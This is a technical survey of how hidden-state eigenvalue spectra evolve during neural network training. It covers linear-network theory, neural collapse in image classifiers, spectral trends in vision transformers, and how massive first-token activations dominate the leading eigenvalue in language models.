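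Real networks violate all of these assumptions, and any one violation can mean that an eigenvalue no longer corresponds to a feature. The theories below still assume a squared-error loss. Li and colleagues have a separate toy model for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and Liu and colleagues have one for modular arithmetic.

### Inputs with unequal variances

If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma_x$, the hidden states have covariance $W_1\Sigma_xW_1^{\top}$. Random initial weights therefore carry the input's largest variances into the hidden layer, so $\lambda_1$ may be clearly larger than the other eigenvalues before the first training step.

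Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, solve this case exactly for a very wide two-layer linear network. The network learns to imitate a "teacher", a fixed linear map that supplies the correct outputs. Write $\sigma_k^2$ for the input variance along direction $k$, $\theta_k$ for the teacher's strength along it, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ for the initial variances of the weights in the two layers. With $S=\omega_1+\omega_2$, the hidden-state eigenvalue is

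$$\lambda_k(t) = \sigma_k^2\omega_1 + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2}\left(\sqrt{S^2+4g_k(t)^2}-S\right).$$

The first term comes from the inputs and never changes. The second comes from learning, during which $g_k$ rises from zero to $\gamma\theta_k$. The scale factor $\gamma$ determines how far the weights have to move.

If an input direction has variance 50 and $\omega_1=0.1$, its eigenvalue starts at 5. If the teacher's output doesn't depend on this direction, the eigenvalue is still 5 at the end of training, and it can be larger than the eigenvalue of every feature the network has learned.

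Nakamuta and Teramae then let the input variances fall as $k^{-\alpha_0}$ and the teacher's squared strengths as $k^{-\beta}$. At the start, the spectral exponent of the hidden states is $\alpha_0$, the same as that of the inputs. Early in training, $g_k$ is proportional to $\sigma_k^2\theta_k t$, and while it is much smaller than $S$ the learned term is about $\sigma_k^2g_k^2/S$. This is proportional to $\sigma_k^6\theta_k^2$, so where the learned term already dominates, the exponent is $3\alpha_0+\beta$. Once a mode has finished learning, there are two possibilities:

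- If mainly the first layer has changed, the learned term is proportional to $\sigma_k^2\theta_k^2$ and the exponent is $\alpha_0+\beta$.
- If both layers have changed substantially, the learned term is proportional to $\sigma_k^2\theta_k$ and the exponent is $\alpha_0+\beta/2$.

With $\alpha_0=\beta=1$, the exponent near the head of the spectrum can rise from 1 towards 4 and then fall to 2 or 1.5. It overshoots because the network learns the strong modes first and the weaker ones later. Far enough down the tail, the inherited term always dominates and the exponent stays at $\alpha_0$.

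The formula closely matched simulations of finite-width linear networks. In a nonlinear network with the same kind of artificial inputs and teacher, the exponent moved from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_0+\beta$ over a limited range of ranks. The theory assumes infinite width, unlimited data, and a teacher whose directions line up with the principal directions of the inputs. The full sequence of exponents also appears only if the second layer starts with much larger weights than the first. Nakamuta and Teramae leave tests on real data and large models to future work.

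### Large initial weights

Because training conserves $b^2-c^2$, a network whose two layers start out unbalanced can learn a mode while its hidden-state eigenvalue $b^2$ barely changes. If the mode with $s=3$ instead starts with an incoming gain of $b=10$ and an outgoing gain of $c=0$, then $b^2-c^2$ stays at 100 throughout training. Once the network has learned the whole mode, $bc=3$, so the eigenvalue has grown only from 100 to 100.09.

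If training instead starts from $b=0$ and $c=10$, the final eigenvalue is 0.09, compared with 3 when it starts from small, balanced weights. All three trained networks compute the same function.

When the initial weights are large enough, a network can learn mainly by adjusting how it reads out hidden states that barely change. This is the fixed-feature regime, which many papers call "lazy". In the feature-learning, or "rich", regime, the hidden states change substantially. In Nakamuta and Teramae's model, the network is in the fixed-feature regime when $\gamma$ is so small relative to the initial weights that the learned term never exceeds the inherited term, even for the strongest mode. The spectral exponent then hardly changes.

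Wang, Engel and colleagues showed in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2023) that the learning rate and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can make the same difference. They trained a two-layer tanh network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 artificial examples, always from the same initial weights. They examined the matrix of inner products between the hidden states of every pair of inputs. Its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of the uncentred covariance matrix up to a constant factor.

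| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | Unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | Unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22.0 | One eigenvalue outside the rest | 0.238 |
| Adam, an adaptive optimiser | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

A model with fixed features had a test error of 0.319. The first two networks did worse, but they still explained more than 60% of the variance in the test outputs, so they had learned a good deal with no visible change in the spectrum. At the high learning rate, the eigenvector of the isolated eigenvalue lined up with the teacher.

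Wang and colleagues also proved that, for a sufficiently wide network and a small enough learning rate, the overall distribution of eigenvalues stays the same under gradient descent. Their theorem still allows for a few isolated eigenvalues. Heavy-tailed weight spectra don't guarantee low test error, and their experiments ruled out a causal link between the two.

### Features hidden among random weights

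Random initial weights can also hide a feature while the network is learning it. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analyse a single weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. The teacher is the matrix $uv^{\top}$, which contains only one feature, and the inputs are whitened. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the weights are

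$$W_t = (1-\eta)^tW_0 + \left[1-(1-\eta)^t\right]uv^{\top}.$$

The random initial weights $W_0$ fade while the teacher's feature grows. The eigenvalues of $WW^{\top}$ start as a continuous bulk that follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, the same law that describes sampling noise in estimated eigenvalues. One eigenvalue leaves this bulk when the feature passes a Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold, at

$$t_c = -\frac{\ln(1+r^{1/4}\sigma)}{\ln(1-\eta)}, \qquad r = \frac{N}{D},$$

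where $\sigma$ is the typical length of a row of $W_0$. For $r=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, this happens after 5.8 steps if $\sigma=1$ and after 12 steps if $\sigma=3$.

By $t_c$, the network has already done much of its learning. The error $uv^{\top}-W_t$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta$ at every step, so the loss has fallen by 70% for $\sigma=1$ and by 92% for $\sigma=3$. The largest eigenvalue falls at first because training removes the network's random initial outputs. For $\sigma=1$, the formulas give a fall from 2.91 to about 0.62 near step 10, followed by a slow rise towards 1.

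These are eigenvalues of the weights, but because the inputs are whitened, $WW^{\top}$ is also the covariance of the layer's outputs.

In simulations with $N=100$, the largest eigenvalue after one update followed the predicted curve, staying at the edge of the bulk for small steps and separating from the bulk for larger ones. Park and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Training worked well only within a range of step sizes and initial variances. In that range, the leading directions of the first-layer weights became similar across random seeds and showed recognisable facial features.

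For somewhat larger steps, the first direction still agreed across seeds, but the leading directions closely matched the principal components of the photographs. Agreement across seeds is therefore not enough to show that a direction is useful for the task, because the networks receive the same inputs whatever their seed.

In deeper networks, the theory covers only the first layer. In a single-layer network, the gradient is a combination of the network's weights and the teacher's weights, so we can track the random part and the feature separately. This still works for the first layer of a deeper network because its inputs are the fixed data. A later layer's inputs depend on the changing weights below it and generally differ from the inputs to the teacher's corresponding layer, so its gradient no longer splits into its own weights and the teacher's. Even for the first layer, the analysis of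 nonlinear networks covers mainly the first training step. The experiments with deeper networks also examine only first-layer weights.

### More layers

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve a linear model that extends to any number of layers. They ask when a concept gains a consistent direction in the hidden states. Their data contain red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average hidden state of red circles from that of red squares gives one "shape" direction, and doing the same for blue shapes gives another. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colours.

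This cosine depends on two eigenvalues. $\lambda_S$ belongs to the mode that separates squares from circles. $\lambda_I$ belongs to an interaction mode that separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. The formula is

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\lambda_S-\lambda_I}{\lambda_S+\lambda_I}.$$

The model assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden states, subject to a penalty of strength $1/\gamma$ on their size. It also assumes a symmetry that keeps the modes separate. Each eigenvalue then obeys

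$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma x_my_m\lambda_m}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2},$$

where $x_m$ and $y_m$ are the strengths of the same mode in the inputs and in the correct outputs. As in the two-layer network above, small eigenvalues grow exponentially, and the mode with the larger product $x_my_m$ grows faster.

In this model, however, the eigenvalues never level off. When $\lambda_m$ is large, it grows roughly as the square root of time. The penalty applies only to the output weights, so the network can keep lowering the penalty by enlarging the hidden states and shrinking those weights. The eigenvalues may therefore rise slowly late in training without the network learning a new feature.

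In the long run, the ratio $\lambda_I/\lambda_S$ approaches $\sqrt{x_Iy_I/(x_Sy_S)}$. Suppose that the product $x_my_m$ is four times as large for shape as for the interaction, and that both eigenvalues start equal and tiny. The cosine starts at 0, climbs almost to 1 as the shape eigenvalue grows, and then falls back towards 1/3 as the interaction eigenvalue grows too. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the cosine gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. With very small initial weights, training could easily end before the cosine starts to fall.

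For $L$ hidden layers whose gains on each mode stay equal, the equation for the last hidden layer becomes

$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = \frac{2L\gamma\,y_m\,x_m^{1/L}\,\lambda_m^{2-1/L}}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2}.$$

With one hidden layer, a small eigenvalue grows at a constant rate relative to its size. With four, this relative rate is proportional to $\lambda_m^{3/4}$, so it rises about 32-fold when the eigenvalue grows a hundredfold, as long as $\gamma\lambda_m$ is still small. Deeper linear networks therefore have longer plateaus and sharper rises.

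Equal gains also mean that the logarithm of each mode's eigenvalue changes by the same amount at every layer. If the input has $\lambda_I/\lambda_S=1$ and the second of two hidden layers has 0.01, the first has 0.1. The cosines are 0 at the input, 0.82 at the first hidden layer and 0.98 at the second. Each layer contributes to the change, so features become gradually more distinct with depth.

Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small convolutional networks, using 20 random seeds and 1,000 images for each combination of shape and colour. As predicted, larger initial weights lowered the highest cosine reached during training. The final cosine was higher in deeper networks, and it also increased from layer to layer within a network. The tests measured the cosines but didn't check the predicted time course of each eigenvalue.

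### Nonlinear layers

A nonlinear function can mix modes that are separate in a linear network, so an eigenvalue may not correspond to a single feature. Yang and colleagues extend their theory to networks with one very wide hidden layer and either a smooth S-shaped function or a leaky ReLU, which scales down negative numbers. They prove that, under the same symmetry, the cosine after the nonlinear function is never larger in absolute value than the cosine before it. With the leaky ReLU, the final cosine depends more on the inputs and less on the correct outputs than it does in a linear network.

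Yang and colleagues tested the first result on two trained transformers by removing the nonlinear function from the feed-forward block just before the point of measurement. In DINOv3, an image model, the shape cosine rose or stayed the same at every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, it rose for all 18 concepts they tried, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. These results support the claim about what the nonlinear function does at one moment, but they don't test the equations for training, which Yang and colleagues couldn't extend to deep nonlinear networks.

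Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, do treat deep nonlinear networks, but only for a simplified form of early training. The layers train one at a time, and each starts with much smaller weights than the layer before it. If $z_i$ is the hidden state that enters the layer for example $i$, and $y_i$ is that example's label with the average label subtracted, the key matrix is

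$$C = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,z_iz_i^{\top}.$$

Without the factor $y_i$, $C$ would be the uncentred covariance matrix. To see the difference, suppose two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and the hidden states have mean zero in both. A direction with variance 100 in both classes has variance 100 in the covariance matrix but contributes 0 to $C$. A direction with variance 3 in one class and 1 in the other has an overall variance of 2 but contributes 1 to $C$.

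To leading order, the weights $w$ of each unit drift along the direction that correlates best with the label and also change in proportion to $Cw$. The second change multiplies the part of $w$ along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$ by about $e^{q\kappa t}$, where $q$ is a random number that may have either sign and differs between units. The layer therefore increasingly emphasises the directions with the largest $|\kappa|$. Once its weights have grown along these directions, its hidden states vary more with the corresponding features, which can then show up among the leading eigenvalues of the ordinary covariance. However, the next layer may learn from a direction other than the one with the most variance.

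The theory also predicts how much data a feature requires. Its correlation with the label has to exceed the sampling noise, which is at most of order

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{n}},$$

where $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of candidate features and $\rho$ is their typical scale. If these stay the same, a feature with half the correlation needs four times as many examples.

To test this, Dandi and colleagues classified images from the CIFAR-10 dataset as animals or vehicles. They built each layer directly from the leading eigenvectors of $C$ instead of training by gradient descent. The overlap between eigenvectors estimated from small samples and those estimated from 60,000 images rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. This confirms how many examples the method needs to find a direction, but it doesn't show at which training step an ordinary network would learn that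 direction.

A separate experiment trained a network with four hidden layers using gradient descent. When the layers were trained one at a time, each layer's leading features moved towards the predicted ones while that layer trained, and those of earlier layers stayed roughly the same. This layer-by-layer pattern disappeared when all the layers trained together, as they normally do. The theory does not yet cover later training or attention.

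## Leading eigenvalues in image networks

The theories so far apply to small or simplified networks. In recordings from full-size image classifiers, variance usually spreads over more directions as training proceeds. But if training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the last layer's variance can end up confined to one fewer direction than there are classes. With enough classes, this late change can also spread the variance over more directions, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

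### Layer saturation

Layer saturation is the fraction of a layer's directions needed to account for 99% of its variance. Shenk and colleagues recorded it in 20 versions of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, with different depths and numbers of features per layer. Each version learned to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Networks with fewer features per layer had higher saturation and were generally less accurate. Saturation was lower when the same network learned only to distinguish cats from dogs.

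In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020) reduced the lag in the measurement by resetting the running covariance at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training images). They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcuts around some of its layers, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to different sizes. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden states to see how far the network had solved the task by that layer.

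| Image width | Saturation | Accuracy of the layer classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (original) | High in early layers, low in later ones | Stops improving in the later layers |
| 224 pixels (ResNet18's design size) | Fairly even | Improves throughout, with the best final result |
| 1,024 pixels | Low in early layers, high in later ones | Improves mainly in the later layers |

Enlarging an image adds no detail, so the difference must come from how the layers cover it. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to one patch of the image, its receptive field, and this patch grows from layer to layer. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) links the idle layers to a mismatch between the image size and the network. Once the receptive field is larger than the image, later layers can't take in any more of it.

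Richter and colleagues removed the idle layers from a VGG19 network and retrained the rest. The number of weights fell from 20.2 million to 2.4 million, and accuracy rose from 86.63% to 89.35%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that low saturation correctly identified layers the network did not need. Receptive fields, which can be calculated before training, would have identified much the same layers.

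They also tested how much variance a network needs. In 26 trained VGG13 networks, they projected every layer's hidden states onto its leading directions and measured the change in accuracy. Keeping 99.6% of the variance made no detectable difference, but keeping 99% lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The directions beyond saturation's 99% cut-off therefore have a small effect on accuracy.

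Richter, Malihi and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* that saturation starts low, rises during training, and levels off at about the same time as the loss. They could already recognise the idle layers early in a run. When a small network began to overfit, its loss on new images rose but its saturation barely changed, so a steady saturation curve doesn't rule out overfitting. In *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023) also saw a rise during training, in an entropy computed from a different matrix.

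### Neural collapse

The saturation experiments mostly ran for 20 or 30 epochs. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained convolutional networks for 300 or 350 epochs, well past the point where the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They used three families of networks and seven datasets, and measured the hidden states that feed the final classifier.

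These hidden states approached a regular arrangement, which Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse. Each class shrank towards its mean. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between every pair. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

The spectrum of this arrangement follows from its geometry. When the classes are equally common, the covariance matrix is the sum of two parts,

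$$\Sigma = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W,$$

where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within a class. Full collapse makes $\Sigma_W$ zero. Suppose there are $C$ classes, and let the columns of $M$ be the class means after subtracting the overall mean. Then $\Sigma_B = MM^{\top}/C$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $M^{\top}M/C$, the table of inner products between class means divided by $C$.

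If each class mean lies at distance $r$ from the overall mean, its inner product with itself is $r^2$. Its inner product with any other class mean must be $-r^2/(C-1)$, because the columns of $M$ add up to zero. This gives

$$\frac{1}{C}M^{\top}M = \frac{r^2}{C-1}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ has eigenvalue 0, and every vector perpendicular to it has eigenvalue $r^2/(C-1)$. There are therefore $C-1$ equal nonzero eigenvalues, in agreement with a proof in *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) that a collapsed network's solution has rank $C-1$.

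With ten balanced classes, nine eigenvalues remain, each with a share of 1/9, or about 11%. With 100 classes, 99 remain, each with a share of about 1%. If the layer is wide enough, you can predict the final spectrum from the number of classes alone.

Because the nine eigenvalues are equal, a trajectory labelled $\lambda_1$ need not follow any particular class or feature near the end of training, so only the nine-dimensional space as a whole is worth tracking.

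In practice, collapse is never quite complete. Suppose that a layer with 512 activations has collapsed onto ten classes, except that 10% of its variance remains within the classes and is spread evenly over all 512 directions:

| | Full collapse | 10% of variance within classes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue share | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Participation ratio | 9 | 11.1 |
| Effective rank | 9 | 18.4 |
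| Layer saturation | 2% | 90% |

The nine leading eigenvalues hardly change, but the effective rank doubles, and saturation jumps because it now includes hundreds of tiny eigenvalues. A study that reports only saturation could miss collapse altogether.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports measured effective ranks for the covariance of the class means, excluding variance within classes. One training method, which pulls together the hidden states of images with the same label, gave 9.0 on CIFAR-10 and 66.7 on CIFAR-100, compared with predictions of 9 and 99. The result matched the prediction for ten classes, but the 100 class means were not evenly spread.

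The size of other sets of eigenvalues also depends on the number of classes, $C$. In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2026) prove that in a simplified model where several layers collapse, the Hessian for one layer's weights has $C^2$ nonzero eigenvalues, or 16 for four classes.

### The Transformer Geometry Observatory

Papyan and colleagues worked with convolutional networks. In *TGO-I*, the first paper of their Transformer Geometry Observatory, Kapil and Upla (2026) tracked the spectrum of hidden states in ViT-Small/16, an image transformer. The network cuts each image into 196 patches, turns each patch into a token with 384 activations, and adds a class token that it uses to predict the image's class. They trained it for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. After every epoch, they measured its hidden states on the same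 1,000 held-out validation images.

Kapil and Upla pooled all 197 tokens of every image at each of the 12 blocks, which gave 197,000 hidden states per block. The effective rank rose in nearly every layer, and the share of $\lambda_1$ fell in most. The entropy of the spectrum rose quickly at first and more slowly later. The final class token changed the most, ending with the highest effective rank and the lowest $\lambda_1$ share in the network. They contrast this with the common intuition that training concentrates information in a few dominant directions.

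The class token and the blocks are hard to compare directly because their samples differ in both token type and size. Patch tokens make up almost all of each block's sample, whereas the final class token supplies only one hidden state per image. The choice of token might explain the class token's high effective dimension. Its smaller sample probably doesn't, since small samples bias the participation ratio downwards.

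Kapil and Upla suggest three possible explanations for the flatter spectra: the tokens become more distinct from one another, the network learns more meaningful directions, or the activations become less redundant. *TGO-I* tests none of them. In *TGO-II* (2026), Kapil and Upla found that the covariance between tokens remained strong throughout training, so the first explanation is unlikely to be the whole one.

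### Can both trends be right?

Full collapse on ImageNet-100 would leave 99 equal eigenvalues. If a layer starts with an effective rank of 20, collapse onto 100 classes would raise it to 99, while collapse onto ten classes would lower it to 9. A network approaching collapse onto 100 classes might therefore show a rising effective rank and a falling $\lambda_1$ share.

This explanation is untested. The best evidence would be a sharp drop after the 99th eigenvalue of the final class token, but Kapil and Upla don't report looking for one. Another test would be to train the same network on only ten of the classes and see whether the effective rank still rises.

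Kapil and Upla (2026) came closest to testing this in *TGO-III*, where they measured the Fisher ratio in the same kind of network. This ratio is the total variance between classes divided by the total variance within them. Averaged over layers, it fell during the first half of training and then rose above its starting value. It was highest in the last block.

The average distance between class means levelled off after about 20 epochs, so the later rise in the Fisher ratio probably came from a fall in the variance within classes. The number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance within a class also fell after the first quarter of training. Both changes are expected as a network approaches collapse.

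In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla also estimated the local dimension of the hidden states from the distances between each state and its two nearest neighbours. This dimension was highest in block 8 and among the lowest in block 12, the last block. Near neighbours in the last block probably belong to the same class, so a low local dimension together with a high effective rank suggests compact classes that lie in many directions.

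Kapil and Upla conclude that the growing separation of classes is the main cause of the rise in effective rank. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the Fisher ratio measures how much variance lies between classes, not how many directions it occupies. They would need to compute the effective ranks of $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_W$ separately at each epoch. They would also need more images, since 1,000 images give an average of only ten per class.

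Training length may also matter, because collapse develops after the training error has almost vanished. Kapil and Upla don't report the training error, and their run was about a third as long as those of Papyan and colleagues. The Fisher ratio was still rising in the second half of training, which suggests that the classes hadn't finished separating. Nobody in these studies has trained the same transformer for 300 epochs to test this.

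The choice of layer is a weaker explanation, because the flattening in *TGO-I* was strongest in the final class token, where collapse should be easiest to see. It could explain the flatter spectra in the early and middle blocks, since Krishna Kumar (2025) found in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* that collapse emerged only in the final layers of transformers trained on ImageNet.

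Krishna Kumar found incomplete collapse in all three transformers. In ViT-S/16, the measure of variability within classes was 0.546 in the final layer (full collapse would give 0). These results show that transformers can move towards collapse, but without a matched convolutional network for comparison, they don't show that the architecture holds them back. Equally spaced class means would need 999 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, more than ViT-S/16's 384, but those for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100 would fit.

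Researchers have tested the effect of the optimiser directly, though mainly in convolutional networks. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 3,900 training runs for *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. Networks trained with Adam often approached full collapse, while those trained with AdamW did not. The two optimisers differ in how they apply weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. Adam adds it to the gradient before rescaling the gradient, while AdamW applies it to the weights separately.

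With AdamW, collapse was incomplete mainly because the output weights didn't line up with the class means. The hidden-state spectrum depends only on whether each class shrinks towards its mean and the means spread out evenly. In one well-tuned AdamW run, both happened at least as completely as in the best runs with the other optimisers. Using AdamW therefore wouldn't by itself prevent the nine equal eigenvalues, or the 99. Kapil and Upla don't name their optimiser.

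The studies also used different images: Papyan and colleagues used training images, while Kapil and Upla used validation images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, collapse on the training images did not carry over to test images. The vision transformer's spectrum might likewise be much more collapsed on its training images than on its validation images. Running the saved checkpoints on a sample of the training set would be enough to check this.

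## When a single token produces the largest eigenvalue

In the middle layers of most language models, one or a few tokens have massive activations, which are coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical one. The affected token is usually the first in the text. One such token can determine $\lambda_1$ by itself. Changes in $\lambda_1$ during training then reflect changes in that token's activations, regardless of what the network is learning about the other tokens.

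*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports massive activations in many open models, including LLaMA3, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. Image transformers can have them too. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that $\lambda_1$ accounted for 96% of the variance across image patches in DINOv2. It accounted for 4% in a version with registers, which are extra tokens that absorb the large activations.

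### One token among a hundred

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first token's hidden state has norm (length) 100, and the other 99 hidden states have norm 1. For simplicity, assume those 99 are perpendicular to the first and average to zero. The squared norms add up to 10,099, and the first token contributes 10,000 of that, or 99.02%.

Subtracting the mean hardly changes this, because the mean lies one unit from the origin, close to the 99 ordinary tokens and far from the first. The covariance matrix has $\lambda_1=100$ and its other eigenvalues add up to 1, so $\lambda_1$ makes up 99.01% of the total.

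More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the tokens is at distance $D$ from the rest, the gap between the two groups adds a variance of $f(1-f)D^2$. Centring removes a massive activation completely only if it has the same value in every token.

The formula also implies that $\lambda_1$ depends on text length, because one unusual token per text is a smaller fraction of a longer text. Delisle and Tan's measurements on Pythia-160M fit this well. $\lambda_1$ made up 88% of the sum of all eigenvalues with 128-token texts, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of $\lambda_1$ to all the other eigenvalues combined fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49, or roughly fourfold each time the texts became four times longer. Two studies of the same model can report very different leading eigenvalues simply because they used texts of different lengths.

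The share can also make gradual growth look sudden. If the first token in the example has norm $n$, its direction has a share of $n^2/(n^2+100)$. This is 8% at a norm of 3, 50% at 10, 90% at 30 and 99% at 100. If the norm then grows another tenfold, the share barely changes, so a plot of the share shows a jump followed by a plateau.

### A theorem and a test

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version of this result. Let $x_0$ be the first token's hidden state and $x_i$ the others, and define

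$$M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2,\qquad R=\sum_{i\neq0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the spectral exponent.) The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix with these hidden states as rows then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,\qquad\text{so its share is at least}\qquad\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},\quad c=\frac MR.$$

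The largest sum of squared projections onto any single direction is $\sigma_1^2$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $M+\alpha R$, the sum for the direction of $x_0$.

The argument uses only linear algebra and assumes nothing about training or architecture. It is written for uncentred hidden states from a single text, but the inequality holds for any matrix, including one with the mean subtracted. The argument considers only one massive token, and several may dominate a few directions instead of one.

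In the 100-token example, $c$ is 101 and $\alpha$ is 0, so the bound gives 99.02%. A companion bound on the entropy limits the uncentred effective rank to about 1.11, however the other 99 tokens are arranged. Only the ratio $c$ matters, not the first token's norm by itself. In Gemma 7B, the first token has a large norm from the start, and the disparity arises because the other tokens' norms shrink.

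The other tokens might also lie along a few directions, so the theorem doesn't show that this one token causes the shape of real spectra. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether it does in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

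The deletion also removed the attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large part of a head's attention regardless of their meaning. The proportion of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations develop in several stages, and only deleting every stage removed the compression entirely. The link with sinks is weaker than the link with entropy, and in some models sinks persisted after the spectrum had spread out.

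### When the spike appears in training

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tracked Pythia 410M and 6.9B during training. The first token's large norm, the low entropy and the attention sinks appeared together around step 1,000 and persisted to the end. Their checkpoints jump from step 1 to step 1,000, so the onset could lie anywhere in that interval. They used only one prompt, a maths word problem.

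The spike keeps changing after it appears. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. None had massive activations at initialisation. In the middle layers, the ratio rose quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and was still rising when training ended. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

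Conjecture's earlier *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) found that the largest activation in small Pythia models rose rapidly, peaked and then declined slowly. The two results may be compatible, because the ratio of the largest activation to the median can keep rising while the largest activation falls, if the median falls faster. The steady climb in the ratio was also clearest in models with at least 410 million weights.

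So a rise in a middle layer's $\lambda_1$ early in training may mean only that the spike has formed. The spike alone can't explain the three phases that Li and colleagues found in pretraining, because they measured the last token of each sequence.

### How the spike forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the spike through several Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward block of the seventh layer, out of 36, creates it. For the affected tokens, the block's output in each spiking coordinate $k$ is approximately

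$$g_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the token's normalised hidden state, $s$ is a fixed direction and $g_k$ is a very large gain. The derivation uses Llama 2 7B, and the details differ between models. All the spiking coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so a token that lines up with it sets them all off together, in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token lines up so reliably because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text, and over 98% of them spiked in every model tested. Full stops and line breaks can spike elsewhere because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

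Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that the spike emerges at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. They attribute it partly to the normalisation just before the feed-forward block, which amplifies the first token more than the rest. From that layer on, the first token's hidden state pointed in almost the same direction whatever the text.

The spike then persists in the residual stream because later blocks only add to the stream, and the values they add in those coordinates are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. When *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed the residual connections, massive activations still formed but mostly failed to spread to later layers. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

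Delisle and Tan measured the effect on the spectrum layer by layer in Pythia-160M. The share of $\lambda_1$ was 5% at the input, 93% at layer 3, 87% at layer 8, 64% after the last layer and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it was about 5% or less everywhere.

The other blocks can cope with such large numbers because their inputs are normalised. RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean, rescales each token's $d$ activations to have norm $\sqrt d$. Suppose a token has 4,096 activations, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1. After RMSNorm, the spike is about 64 and the rest are about 0.06. This almost erases the token's individual content, leaving nearly the same vector for every spiking token. Attention heads can use this vector as a fixed target for attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

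### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a related problem with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. In the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, one to five coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated the similarity. After they removed a single coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones.

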